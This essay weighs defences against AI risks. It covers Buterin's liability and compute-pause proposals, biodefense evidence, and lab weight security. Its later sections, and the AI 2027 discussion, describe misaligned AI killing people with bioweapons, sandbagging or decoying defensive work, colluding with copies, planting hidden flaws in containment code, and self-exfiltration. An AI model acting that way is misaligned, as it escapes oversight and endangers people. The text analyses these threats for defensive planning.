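Many protective tools, such as the flaw-finder, are dual-use, meaning that attackers can use them too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give other examples from coordination: tools that help groups act together could help a small clique keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could make extortion threats more credible.

Buterin proposes to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. Air filters and secure software make people harder to harm without requiring anyone to identify the attacker. A surveillance network has to identify people, and a government or a powerful AI could take it over and use it to attack them. That risk is a good reason to prefer passive defenses, but they won't always be available. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because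 giving everyone body armor isn't practical.

Another option is to restrict a dual-use tool and share what it produces. A developer could use its agents to find software flaws and publish only the fixes, which would give defenders a head start. But this requires people to trust the developer, and Buterin wants to avoid that dependence. This option conflicts most with his approach when a tool is very useful to both attackers and defenders and a single company has the best version of it.

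### Short timelines and a compute pause

The objection to his first essay that Buterin found most compelling was that there might not be time to build all these defenses. People could build them if superintelligence were 50 years away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later, they may also have to slow down dangerous AI through regulation. His first essay had said little about how to do this, so in January 2025 he considered what rules he would support if the most dangerous AI might be five years away.

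His first answer is to make people liable for the damage they cause. He would put liability mainly on users, because they decide what an AI does, and this would encourage developers to build tools that stay under their users' control. Since some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, he would also consider liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. A less common proposal is to hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to secure their own equipment, so cyber hardening would no longer depend only on how an AI developer allocates AI labor.

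Liability has serious limits. Buterin accepts that it does little about militaries. Courts also award damages after the harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction.

If liability were not enough, he would want to be able to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI chips could contain trusted hardware that stops them running unless they receive three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could secretly exempt a favored company or army. The system would not cover consumer computers.

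Such a cut would also remove most of the AI research labor available for defense. If labor falls in proportion to compute, agents with 10% of normal compute would do about ten weeks of normal work in two years, and agents with 1% would do about one week. The signature system would also stop the defenders' data centers, so much of the remaining AI work would have to run on consumer machines. The pause would therefore be most useful for slow work that people do, such as clinical trials. An allocator who expected a pause would want agents to finish designs and software before it started.

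Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, because something that requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily accomplish as much as a hundred years of complacent work, but he gives no evidence for that ratio. The signature system would also take time, since data centers would first have to replace their existing chips. His reply gives a plausible way to gain time if preparation starts early, but it would help much less if only a year or two remained.

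### If the defenders have AI too

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superhuman AI. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that spread quietly in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin responds that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new abilities but leaves everyone else's defenses about where they were, even though people in it cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

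He estimates that better air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it 18-fold, if their effects don't overlap. The figures are rough guesses about technology that people would have to deploy very widely. But the defenses don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a lot of power might not risk an attack that is likely to partly fail.

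Buterin says collective defense would need three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every defense at once. It must also not control information so much that it can persuade people they do not need to defend themselves. To help with the last condition, he wants people to have their own loyal AI that can check information from other AI systems. He thinks it would be enough at first for politicians, civil servants and other important decision-makers to have it.

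This changes Buterin's view of other policies. He still supports alignment research and slowing down superintelligence, but he thinks racing to build one dominant AI is dangerous even if its builders mean well, because defense is least realistic when one actor gets far ahead. He also thinks opposing the release of open-weight models becomes riskier. An allocator who accepts this would be more cautious about assigning labor to laboratory security, since it may widen the leader's advantage. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin on open models and on the danger of a single dominant AI, but disagrees about whether the defenses would work.

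In Kokotajlo's scenario, nobody has worked out how to make advanced AI loyal to anyone, so people have no loyal AI to protect them. The leading companies have also absorbed or defeated their rivals. The AI researcher Abram Demski adds in the same discussion that AI systems allied with the attacker would build the defensive technology, and could build it badly. Having more companies might not solve this, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against people and divide the gains.

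Tom Davidson is more hopeful. He suggests that a developer could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and compare the answer with a list from human experts. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Davidson also thinks one misaligned AI might betray the others in return for a deal with humans. Kokotajlo replies that a misaligned AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it, and people would disagree about whether this was suspicious. Kokotajlo also fears that aligned AI six months behind would lose, while Davidson thinks six months matters little when building the physical infrastructure takes years.

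Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that people would prepare in time. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example counts against assuming that defenses will arrive automatically, but it also supports Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's case for accelerating them deliberately.

Demski's point about sabotage applies mainly to defenses that people build with the help of the dangerous AI. It applies much less to filters already in buildings, or to software that engineers secured earlier with weaker AI whose work they could check. This favors starting protective work before AI becomes too capable to supervise, even if misalignment is the main concern. But a superintelligence might find an attack that nobody had prepared for, and Kokotajlo argues that even a country with secure networks could lose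 a war to the superintelligence's robot army. He thinks people might survive if weaker AI systems were misaligned, but not if the most powerful ones were.

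## Biodefense if biological misuse comes first

Some strategists expect a biological attack to be the first major risk to arrive. If they are right, clean indoor air, early warning and fast vaccines would be among the most urgent of Buterin's defenses. A biological attack might need only a few people, whereas a war or a coup needs many, some of whom might refuse. An infectious disease also spreads by itself, so a small effort can do great harm. The attacker may also keep the advantage, because an attacker needs one pathogen to work once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a response and deliver it to millions or billions of people.

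How near the danger is depends partly on how much AI adds to what people can already do. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, which helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. But the tools can't invent a virus from nothing, and attackers still need materials from the biology supply chain. On this view, the near-term risk resembles that of natural pandemics and older weapons programs, so the main defense is the ability to counter known viruses. However, RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes viruses that AI models designed earlier that year as entirely new, though these infect bacteria, not people.

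In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* collects reactions from experts, who disagree about what the cases show. The virologist Marc Eloit saw nothing that the users could not have done without AI, though he thinks AI puts such methods within reach of more people. Kevin Esvelt of MIT saw no evidence of an imminent attack, but he worries about the combination of AI that speeds up advanced biology, a drug and vaccine supply chain dependent on overseas raw materials, and falling trust in public health institutions. In these cases people used AI as an assistant, and there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

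### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence about beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

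The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

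Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial was also too small for such low success rates. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

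Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial a poor guide to later models, because developers can correct bad advice much sooner than a beginner can learn careful technique.

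Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

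Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company also classifies two of its less restricted models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with it gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. None has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the score for a world-leading expert.

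Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 mostly because of poor judgment. It rarely had new ideas, and its plans were too optimistic. It also presented guesses as established figures and sometimes misreported the findings of published studies. People with enough expertise to challenge it caught these errors, while others carried them into their own work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, calls the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models and states that the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the policy used to focus on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that a model replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that only assists experts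 seems more likely to meet the old wording than the new one.

### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

The findings of the trial and the system cards can both be correct. They tested models about a year apart, and Anthropic's testers included experts who knew how to get good answers from a model and when to distrust them. The trial measured whether people produced working samples, while most of Anthropic's tests measured knowledge, predictions and written plans. A model could greatly improve someone's plan without helping them much with practical problems such as repeatedly contaminating the cells.

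They also use different burdens of proof. Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed that AI helps, while Anthropic applies the CB-1 label when it can't be confident that a model falls short. An estimate of 1.4 with an upper limit of 2.6 does not pass the first test, but it could justify caution under the second. Anthropic is also judging its own products, and a CB-2 finding would presumably bring expensive restrictions. But it tightened its biology safeguards for both Mythos models without making that finding.

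Overall, the evidence suggests that current models help trained people more than they help beginners. An allocator deciding whether biological misuse comes first would learn a lot from repeating the novice trial with current models and more participants. The trial would cost far less than most of the defenses its results might justify.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order DNA from specialized companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences before filling it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could defeat this check. They used freely available design software to create altered versions of proteins of concern. The screening tools that suppliers use failed to flag thousands of the resulting sequences.

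The team then wrote and deployed patches, which Wittmann and colleagues report greatly improved detection of the altered versions most likely to work like the originals. *The Paraphrase Project*, which presents the research, dates a first technical report on the problem to October 2023, two years before the paper appeared in *Science*. Suppliers had the patches before the wider public read about the gap.

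More AI labor could greatly speed up this kind of work. Agents can generate new variants, see which ones the software misses, write a patch and check that it does not flag too many harmless orders. Each round has a clear score. The work never finishes because design tools keep improving. IDT, a DNA supplier, lists continuous testing against new variants among the study's recommendations. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raises the harder problem of predicting which proteins that nobody has made yet would be dangerous. Agents may help less there, since confirming a prediction can require laboratory experiments.

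Better screening software doesn't help at companies that don't use it. Suppose the software catches 95% of dangerous orders, but the companies that use it hold only 80% of the market. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then succeeds 24% of the time. Raising the software's detection rate to 99% lowers this to about 21%, while raising the share of the market that screens to 95% lowers it to about 10%. An attacker who knows which companies don't screen would order from one of them, however good the software is elsewhere.

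Governments can close that gap with rules or incentives. Homeland Security Newswire's November 2026 roundup includes new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew qualified praise from biosecurity experts. Some customers can make an AI-designed protein without a supplier because they own the equipment. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, points to a 2023 US executive order that encouraged equipment makers to screen their buyers too. Agents can draft such rules and help check compliance, but they can't make a government adopt them.

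### Finding an outbreak early

If an attack gets past these checks, the next way to limit it is to detect the disease while few people have it. Public health laboratories can take samples from patients, travelers or sewage and check the genetic material in them for anything dangerous or unfamiliar. Forethought lists AI-assisted monitoring of this kind as a promising tool, along with contact-tracing apps that use detailed information about each person to give individual advice.

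AI labor is most useful here for recognizing threats that ordinary software would miss. Radical Numerics, a startup also included in Homeland Security Newswire's roundup, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If such models work, agents could also sort through false alarms and trace related sequences across thousands of samples.

But much of the delay happens before any analysis starts. A city might sample its sewage once a week, take five days to transport and sequence each sample, and spend one day on analysis. New genetic material would be in the sewage for an average of three and a half days before someone collected it, so detection would take nine and a half days on average. Instant analysis would save one day, while daily sampling would save three. Daily sampling needs more staff, more sequencing machines and funding that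 continues between emergencies. Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm before it is certain.

### Designing and testing vaccines and treatments

The June system card gives evidence of how much AI can speed up the design of a defense. Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with specialists in using AI and asked each pair for a plan to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. With Mythos 5, the pairs finished in 16 hours, or two working days, about 36 times as fast as the average estimate. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs with one.

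No pair did the same work without AI, so the comparison depends on the graders' guesses. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, specialists did slightly better than generalists and noticed a technical conflict that the model had missed. The teams also produced only plans and protocols. Someone would still have had to breed resistant plants, grow them, expose them to the fungus and persuade farmers to use them.

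In human medicine, agents can propose vaccine targets, design antibodies and predict which candidates will fail. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, the main recent advance in designing proteins that bind to a target is that a larger share of the designs work. If one design in 10 works instead of one in 100, a laboratory has far fewer to test. Agents can also draft trial protocols and prepare applications to regulators.

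AI systems can't make an immune response develop faster in a volunteer, or reveal a side effect that takes six months to appear. Trials need patients, clinics and time. Manufacturing needs factories, trained workers and the imported raw materials that worry Esvelt. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until that December.

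Outside laboratories may also be unable to use the best models. Anthropic's general-access models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, block some legitimate biology work because the same knowledge could help an attacker. Organizations that pass a verification program can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, but slow approval would waste AI labor that a defender had already paid for.

### Indoor air and protective equipment

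Ventilation, filters, germicidal lamps and good masks can slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. They need much less new science than vaccines do, and a filter that works against one airborne virus will usually work against another. AI agents can model hospital airflow, compare products, improve mask fit or find the buildings where cleaner air would prevent the most infections.

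After that, someone has to buy, install and maintain the equipment. Building codes may need to change, and masks have to be stockpiled before an outbreak because factories can't meet a sudden worldwide demand. These are mostly decisions about funding and purchasing, and better AI models next year would make little difference to them, so there is little reason to wait.

### A response timeline

An invented example shows how much fast design is worth. Authorities discover a new disease when 100 people have had it, and the total doubles every 20 days until a vaccine arrives. Without AI labor or advance preparation, the response takes 300 days:

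- 20 days to design a vaccine;
- 40 days for laboratory and animal tests;
- 120 days for human trials;
- 90 days to start production and make enough doses;
- 30 days to deliver them.

AI labor cuts the design stage from 20 days to 2. Setting up a standby factory in advance cuts production from 90 days to 30, and making advance agreements with trial sites cuts the trials from 120 days to 90.

| Response | Days until delivery | People infected by then |
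|---|---|---|
| No AI labor, no preparation | 300 | 3.3 million |
| AI labor only | 282 | 1.8 million |
| Preparation only | 210 | 145,000 |
| AI labor and preparation | 192 | 78,000 |

The 18 days that AI saves nearly halve the number of infections. But even with instant design, the response would take 280 days, and preparation alone prevents far more infections than AI alone. The other defenses matter just as much. Detecting the disease 20 days sooner would halve every figure in the last column. If cleaner air and masks slowed the doubling time from 20 days to 30, only about 100,000 people would be infected after 300 days, even without AI labor or a standby factory.

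The example also suggests a limit on how many agents biodefense can use well. If clinics can test 20 vaccine candidates a year, agents that design 2,000 add little beyond helping to choose the best 20. An allocator who is sure that biological misuse will come first might therefore give biodefense most of the money but only part of the AI labor.

### Who is paying in 2026

The largest new program is the United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country set it up in the autumn of 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and plans to provide trusted access to its models. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. As the newspaper describes them, these aims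 don't include standby factories or cleaner buildings.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the novice trial.

Policy researchers want more layers of protection than any one program covers. In August 2026, RAND published a strategy for combining several safeguards, which the Hindustan Times lists as restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to get risk, much as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiplied their three layers. It recommends public health plans for when prevention fails, but warns against using them as an excuse to neglect prevention.

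### What has to start early

The time each defense takes determines when work on it must begin. Suppose an allocator expects the danger to become serious in 24 months. A screening update that takes two months could wait until month 22, when AI agents will probably be better and more numerous. Filters for public buildings that take 18 months to buy and install must be ordered by month 6. A standby factory that takes 30 months to build would be six months late even if work began today, so its funder should begin now and adapt an existing factory in the meantime.

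Funders may hesitate to pay for a factory that might be built for the wrong disease. They can reduce that risk by choosing production lines that can switch between vaccines, as well as air filters. They can also pay in stages, starting with designs, permits and supplier contracts, and commit to construction if the evidence of a threat grows. These early stages cost much less than a finished factory and still shorten the schedule by months.

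Some design work can't wait for better agents either, because slow work depends on it. If testing and licensing a vaccine against a known family of viruses takes 20 months, and the danger is 24 months away, testing has to start by month 4. Today's agents should work on a vaccine candidate first, even if next year's agents could design a better one in an afternoon.

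## Laboratory security if weight theft comes first, 2024 onward

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards against biological misuse. Supporters of laboratory security therefore argue that it has to come before the other uses of AI research labor, which all depend on the most capable models staying with developers who try to use them safely.

### Lead time that a thief can take away

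Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its closest rival and plans to stop improving its models for six months to work on alignment. If nothing goes wrong, it resumes three months ahead. But if the rival copies the developer's best model two months into the pause, and needs another month to get it running, the lead is gone halfway through the pause. The developer must then resume with half the alignment work done or let the rival move ahead.

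Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected China to try to steal the weights of any AI that could automate AI research and use them to accelerate its own program. If American developers had a secure lead, he argued, they could use part of it to work on safety, but a narrow lead would push them to race through the most dangerous period. He wanted them to start improving security at once because protection against a state takes years to build.

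*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, makes the same argument through a story. A fictional American developer, OpenBrain, has prepared for criminals and insiders but not for states. Chinese leaders think they may get only one chance to steal its weights, so they must decide whether to steal them now or wait for a better model. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. An AI monitor detects the unusual transfer, but the theft succeeds. The US president approves retaliatory cyberattacks, but they do little because China has already isolated its main data center. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

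The essay and the scenario describe the harm a theft could do, but neither is evidence that one will happen. A thief would also need chips to run the stolen weights. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, so it could run far fewer copies of a stolen model than OpenBrain can. A theft might therefore shorten a lead without ending it.

Forethought argues that better security could also limit how many actors get hold of powerful models, making it easier for those who have them to agree not to race. It adds that the same protection makes it harder for a rogue model to copy itself out of the laboratory. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, Foresight Institute's profile of the director of the Security Level 5 Task Force, the group hopes that containing dangerous models will buy time for technical work on alignment.

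### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave developers and governments a common scale for discussing how well model weights are protected. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each method was for each class. Each of the scale's five security levels is the protection a system needs against the matching class of attacker.

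| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways of using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
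| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Strong encryption, for example, does not help if an attacker can find an unprotected copy. RAND identified eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for leading state groups. A company that has only defended against criminals may not have prepared for any of them.

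RAND found that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It warned that if AI improved quickly, developers would need to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

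### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which leaves them vulnerable to attacks by states. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used access meant for a contractor to get into the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Gaining access to a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows how an outside partner can weaken a developer's security.

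Outsiders can't easily confirm such ratings, because developers have good reasons to keep the details of their defenses secret. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) brought together experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked better methods of auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important projects.

The most detailed plan for the highest level comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI developers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

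In their design, the most sensitive weights stay in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defense failed. A thief could copy out a 3-terabyte model in 50 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need about 35 days at one megabyte per second, which gives defenders much longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and a severe burden on legitimate work.

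A target of 2028 or 2029 is late for anyone who thinks the window may last only a year or two. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the goal. Until then, developers can adopt parts of the design, as Anthropic did when it moved the training of its sensitive models to isolated clusters.

A developer that wants to protect its lead has to protect its ideas as well as its weights, because a rival with enough chips could use stolen ideas to train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with these ideas, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass on an important one in a short conversation.

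### Security work that agents already do

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also ranked projects by cost-effectiveness, meaning importance relative to the effort required and how much others are already doing. Four engineering projects were among the ten most important but not among the ten most cost-effective: writing more secure code, formal verification, tamper-resistant hardware for weights, and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. If AI agents reduced the engineering effort required, some of these projects might move up the cost-effectiveness ranking. This is an inference from the rankings, which came from a workshop of 14 people and seven other experts who judged difficulty. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell related services.

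Code review is the best-established use of AI labor in security. Gekker and colleagues say AI already automates it at a scale that human analysts could not sustain. Agents suit this work because they can often prove a flaw is real by triggering it in a test copy. A developer can use them to harden its own systems, as others do with outside software. Deciding which fixes are safe to install is the hard part, since a hasty patch can break a research system or create a new vulnerability.

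Labs also monitor for unusual access. Suppose staff and agents access sensitive systems a million times a day, and a detector wrongly flags one access in 1,000. The security team then gets about 1,000 false alarms a day, far more than people can investigate carefully. If agents correctly dismiss 98% of those, people have about 20 left to investigate. Anthropic already monitors its own agents in roughly this way, and only a tiny share of flagged transcripts reach a person. This shows that agents can cut the workload, but it doesn't show how often they would dismiss a real theft by a skilled attacker.

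Testing defenses means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. RAND's SL4 includes automated attempts to steal a developer's own weights, and Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked standards for high-end testing second for cost-effectiveness. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can get into a real company's systems, so a sensible developer would run such tests on an isolated copy of its systems, with worthless data in place of the weights.

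Agents can now rewrite old software on a large scale. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner reported porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. The port came to 535,496 lines. Old components often contain kinds of errors that newer programming languages prevent, so rewriting them could make a laboratory much safer. But the port's speed is not evidence that the new code is more secure. Even one serious flaw in every 50,000 lines would leave about 11 in a program that size. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-written code may spread insecure patterns faster than reviewers can correct them.

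### Security work that remains a proposal

The most valuable use of agents may be to remove code. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's view that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability." The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. An engineer who can carefully review 100 lines an hour would need two and a half working years to review 500,000 lines, but only 100 hours to review a 10,000-line core. Agents could trace which parts of a large system the weights depend on, remove the rest and test that everything still works. Reducing the attack surface is a well-established principle and the main theme of RAND's SL3, but nobody has publicly shown agents doing this for a frontier developer's infrastructure.

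A smaller core also makes formal verification more realistic. Verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program always meets a precise requirement, such as never letting one user's process read another's memory. seL4 is a verified operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, and its developers spent around 20 person-years on the proof. At that rate, a program as large as the Bun port would need more than 1,200 person-years. If agents can write most of a proof, verification could take far less human labor, and a small, well-tested program can check each step so that no one has to trust the agent. People still have to choose the right requirement, because a proof that the software never sends weights over the network doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

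Checking configurations is less ambitious and might help sooner. Many breaches result from ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a password exposed, giving a contractor too much access or forgetting about a spare copy. In 2025, researchers' own computers, including laptops, still sometimes held model weights, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI. Ordinary software already compares settings with fixed rules. Agents could go further by reading a company's written policies, looking for exceptions and asking the responsible person to explain each one. An agent with permission to inspect every system would be an attractive target, so it should be able to read settings but not change them.

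### Chips, buildings and people

AI labor can't replace the slowest parts of laboratory security. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can keep weights secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of this protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Developers have to ask for better security features while manufacturers are still planning a chip, years before it reaches a data center. Agents can help design and test the circuits, but factories still have to make the chips and data centers have to install them.

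The draft standard also borrows from US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Facilities would need shielding against stray radio signals, entrances that admit one person at a time, and two people present for sensitive work. Staff with the most access would go through interviews, reference checks and continued monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help, since they lack a government's information and legal powers.

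Finally, labs would have to be willing to work more slowly. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorized access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. The SL5 draft would require large transfers between enclaves to be made on encrypted physical drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

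Such delays use up the lead that security is meant to protect. If stricter rules slow research by 10% for a year, a developer loses about 1.2 months of its lead. If a theft would shorten the lead by five months, the rules save more lead time than they use only if they cut the chance of theft by more than 24 percentage points. Counting the harm that others could do with a stolen model would lower that threshold, perhaps by a lot. Agents could lower it too, by building secure tools that researchers find almost as convenient as the old ones.

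### AI that builds its own containment

If agents do most of this engineering, they will be building defenses meant to contain AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. They expect most defenses against states to also help against such a model, but their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it. In Gekker and colleagues' rankings, studying how an AI might attack the infrastructure it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness.

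Agents that write a security system's code, review it and monitor access could know the whole system, while a human insider usually knows only part of it. They might leave a subtle flaw for a later model to use, or overlook a suspicious transfer by another copy of themselves. Ordinary tests may not find a deliberate flaw, because its author can design it to appear only under rare conditions.

As with other protective work, one answer is to do as much as possible early, while people can still follow the code that the models write. But security software needs constant updates, and later models will probably write them. Early work therefore helps most on a small core that seldom changes, where people have time to check every update.

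The other main answer is independent checking, in which a developer has people and models from different companies review the same code without seeing each other's findings. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If its 30 flaws are also 60% of the total, the code has about 50. The two reviewers found 46 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, and it leaves out flaws that someone has hidden well. Developers can test for this by secretly planting flaws and recording which reviewers catch them.

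The tools need checking as well. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so that it secretly adds a back door even when the source code of both the compiler and the finished program looks clean. A developer that lets agents rebuild its tools should therefore keep older, trusted versions and compare their output with that of the new ones.

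Some protections can also work when the software can't be trusted. If an agent has written a flaw into the monitoring system, a hardware limit on outgoing data still applies, and so does a rule that two people must approve any change to the enclave, as long as they understand what they are approving. None of these measures would guarantee containment of a system much more capable than its reviewers. They are more convincing for the next generation or two of models, which are also the most likely to do the bulk of the security work.

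### When leaks make slowing down cheap

Greenblatt and his co-author describe a case in the *AI 2040* alignment roadmap where poor security makes slowing down easier. If China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, an American slowdown also slows China. The United States gives up little by slowing down, because racing ahead would only have given China more to copy. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an August 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, he similarly thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so the United States could regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

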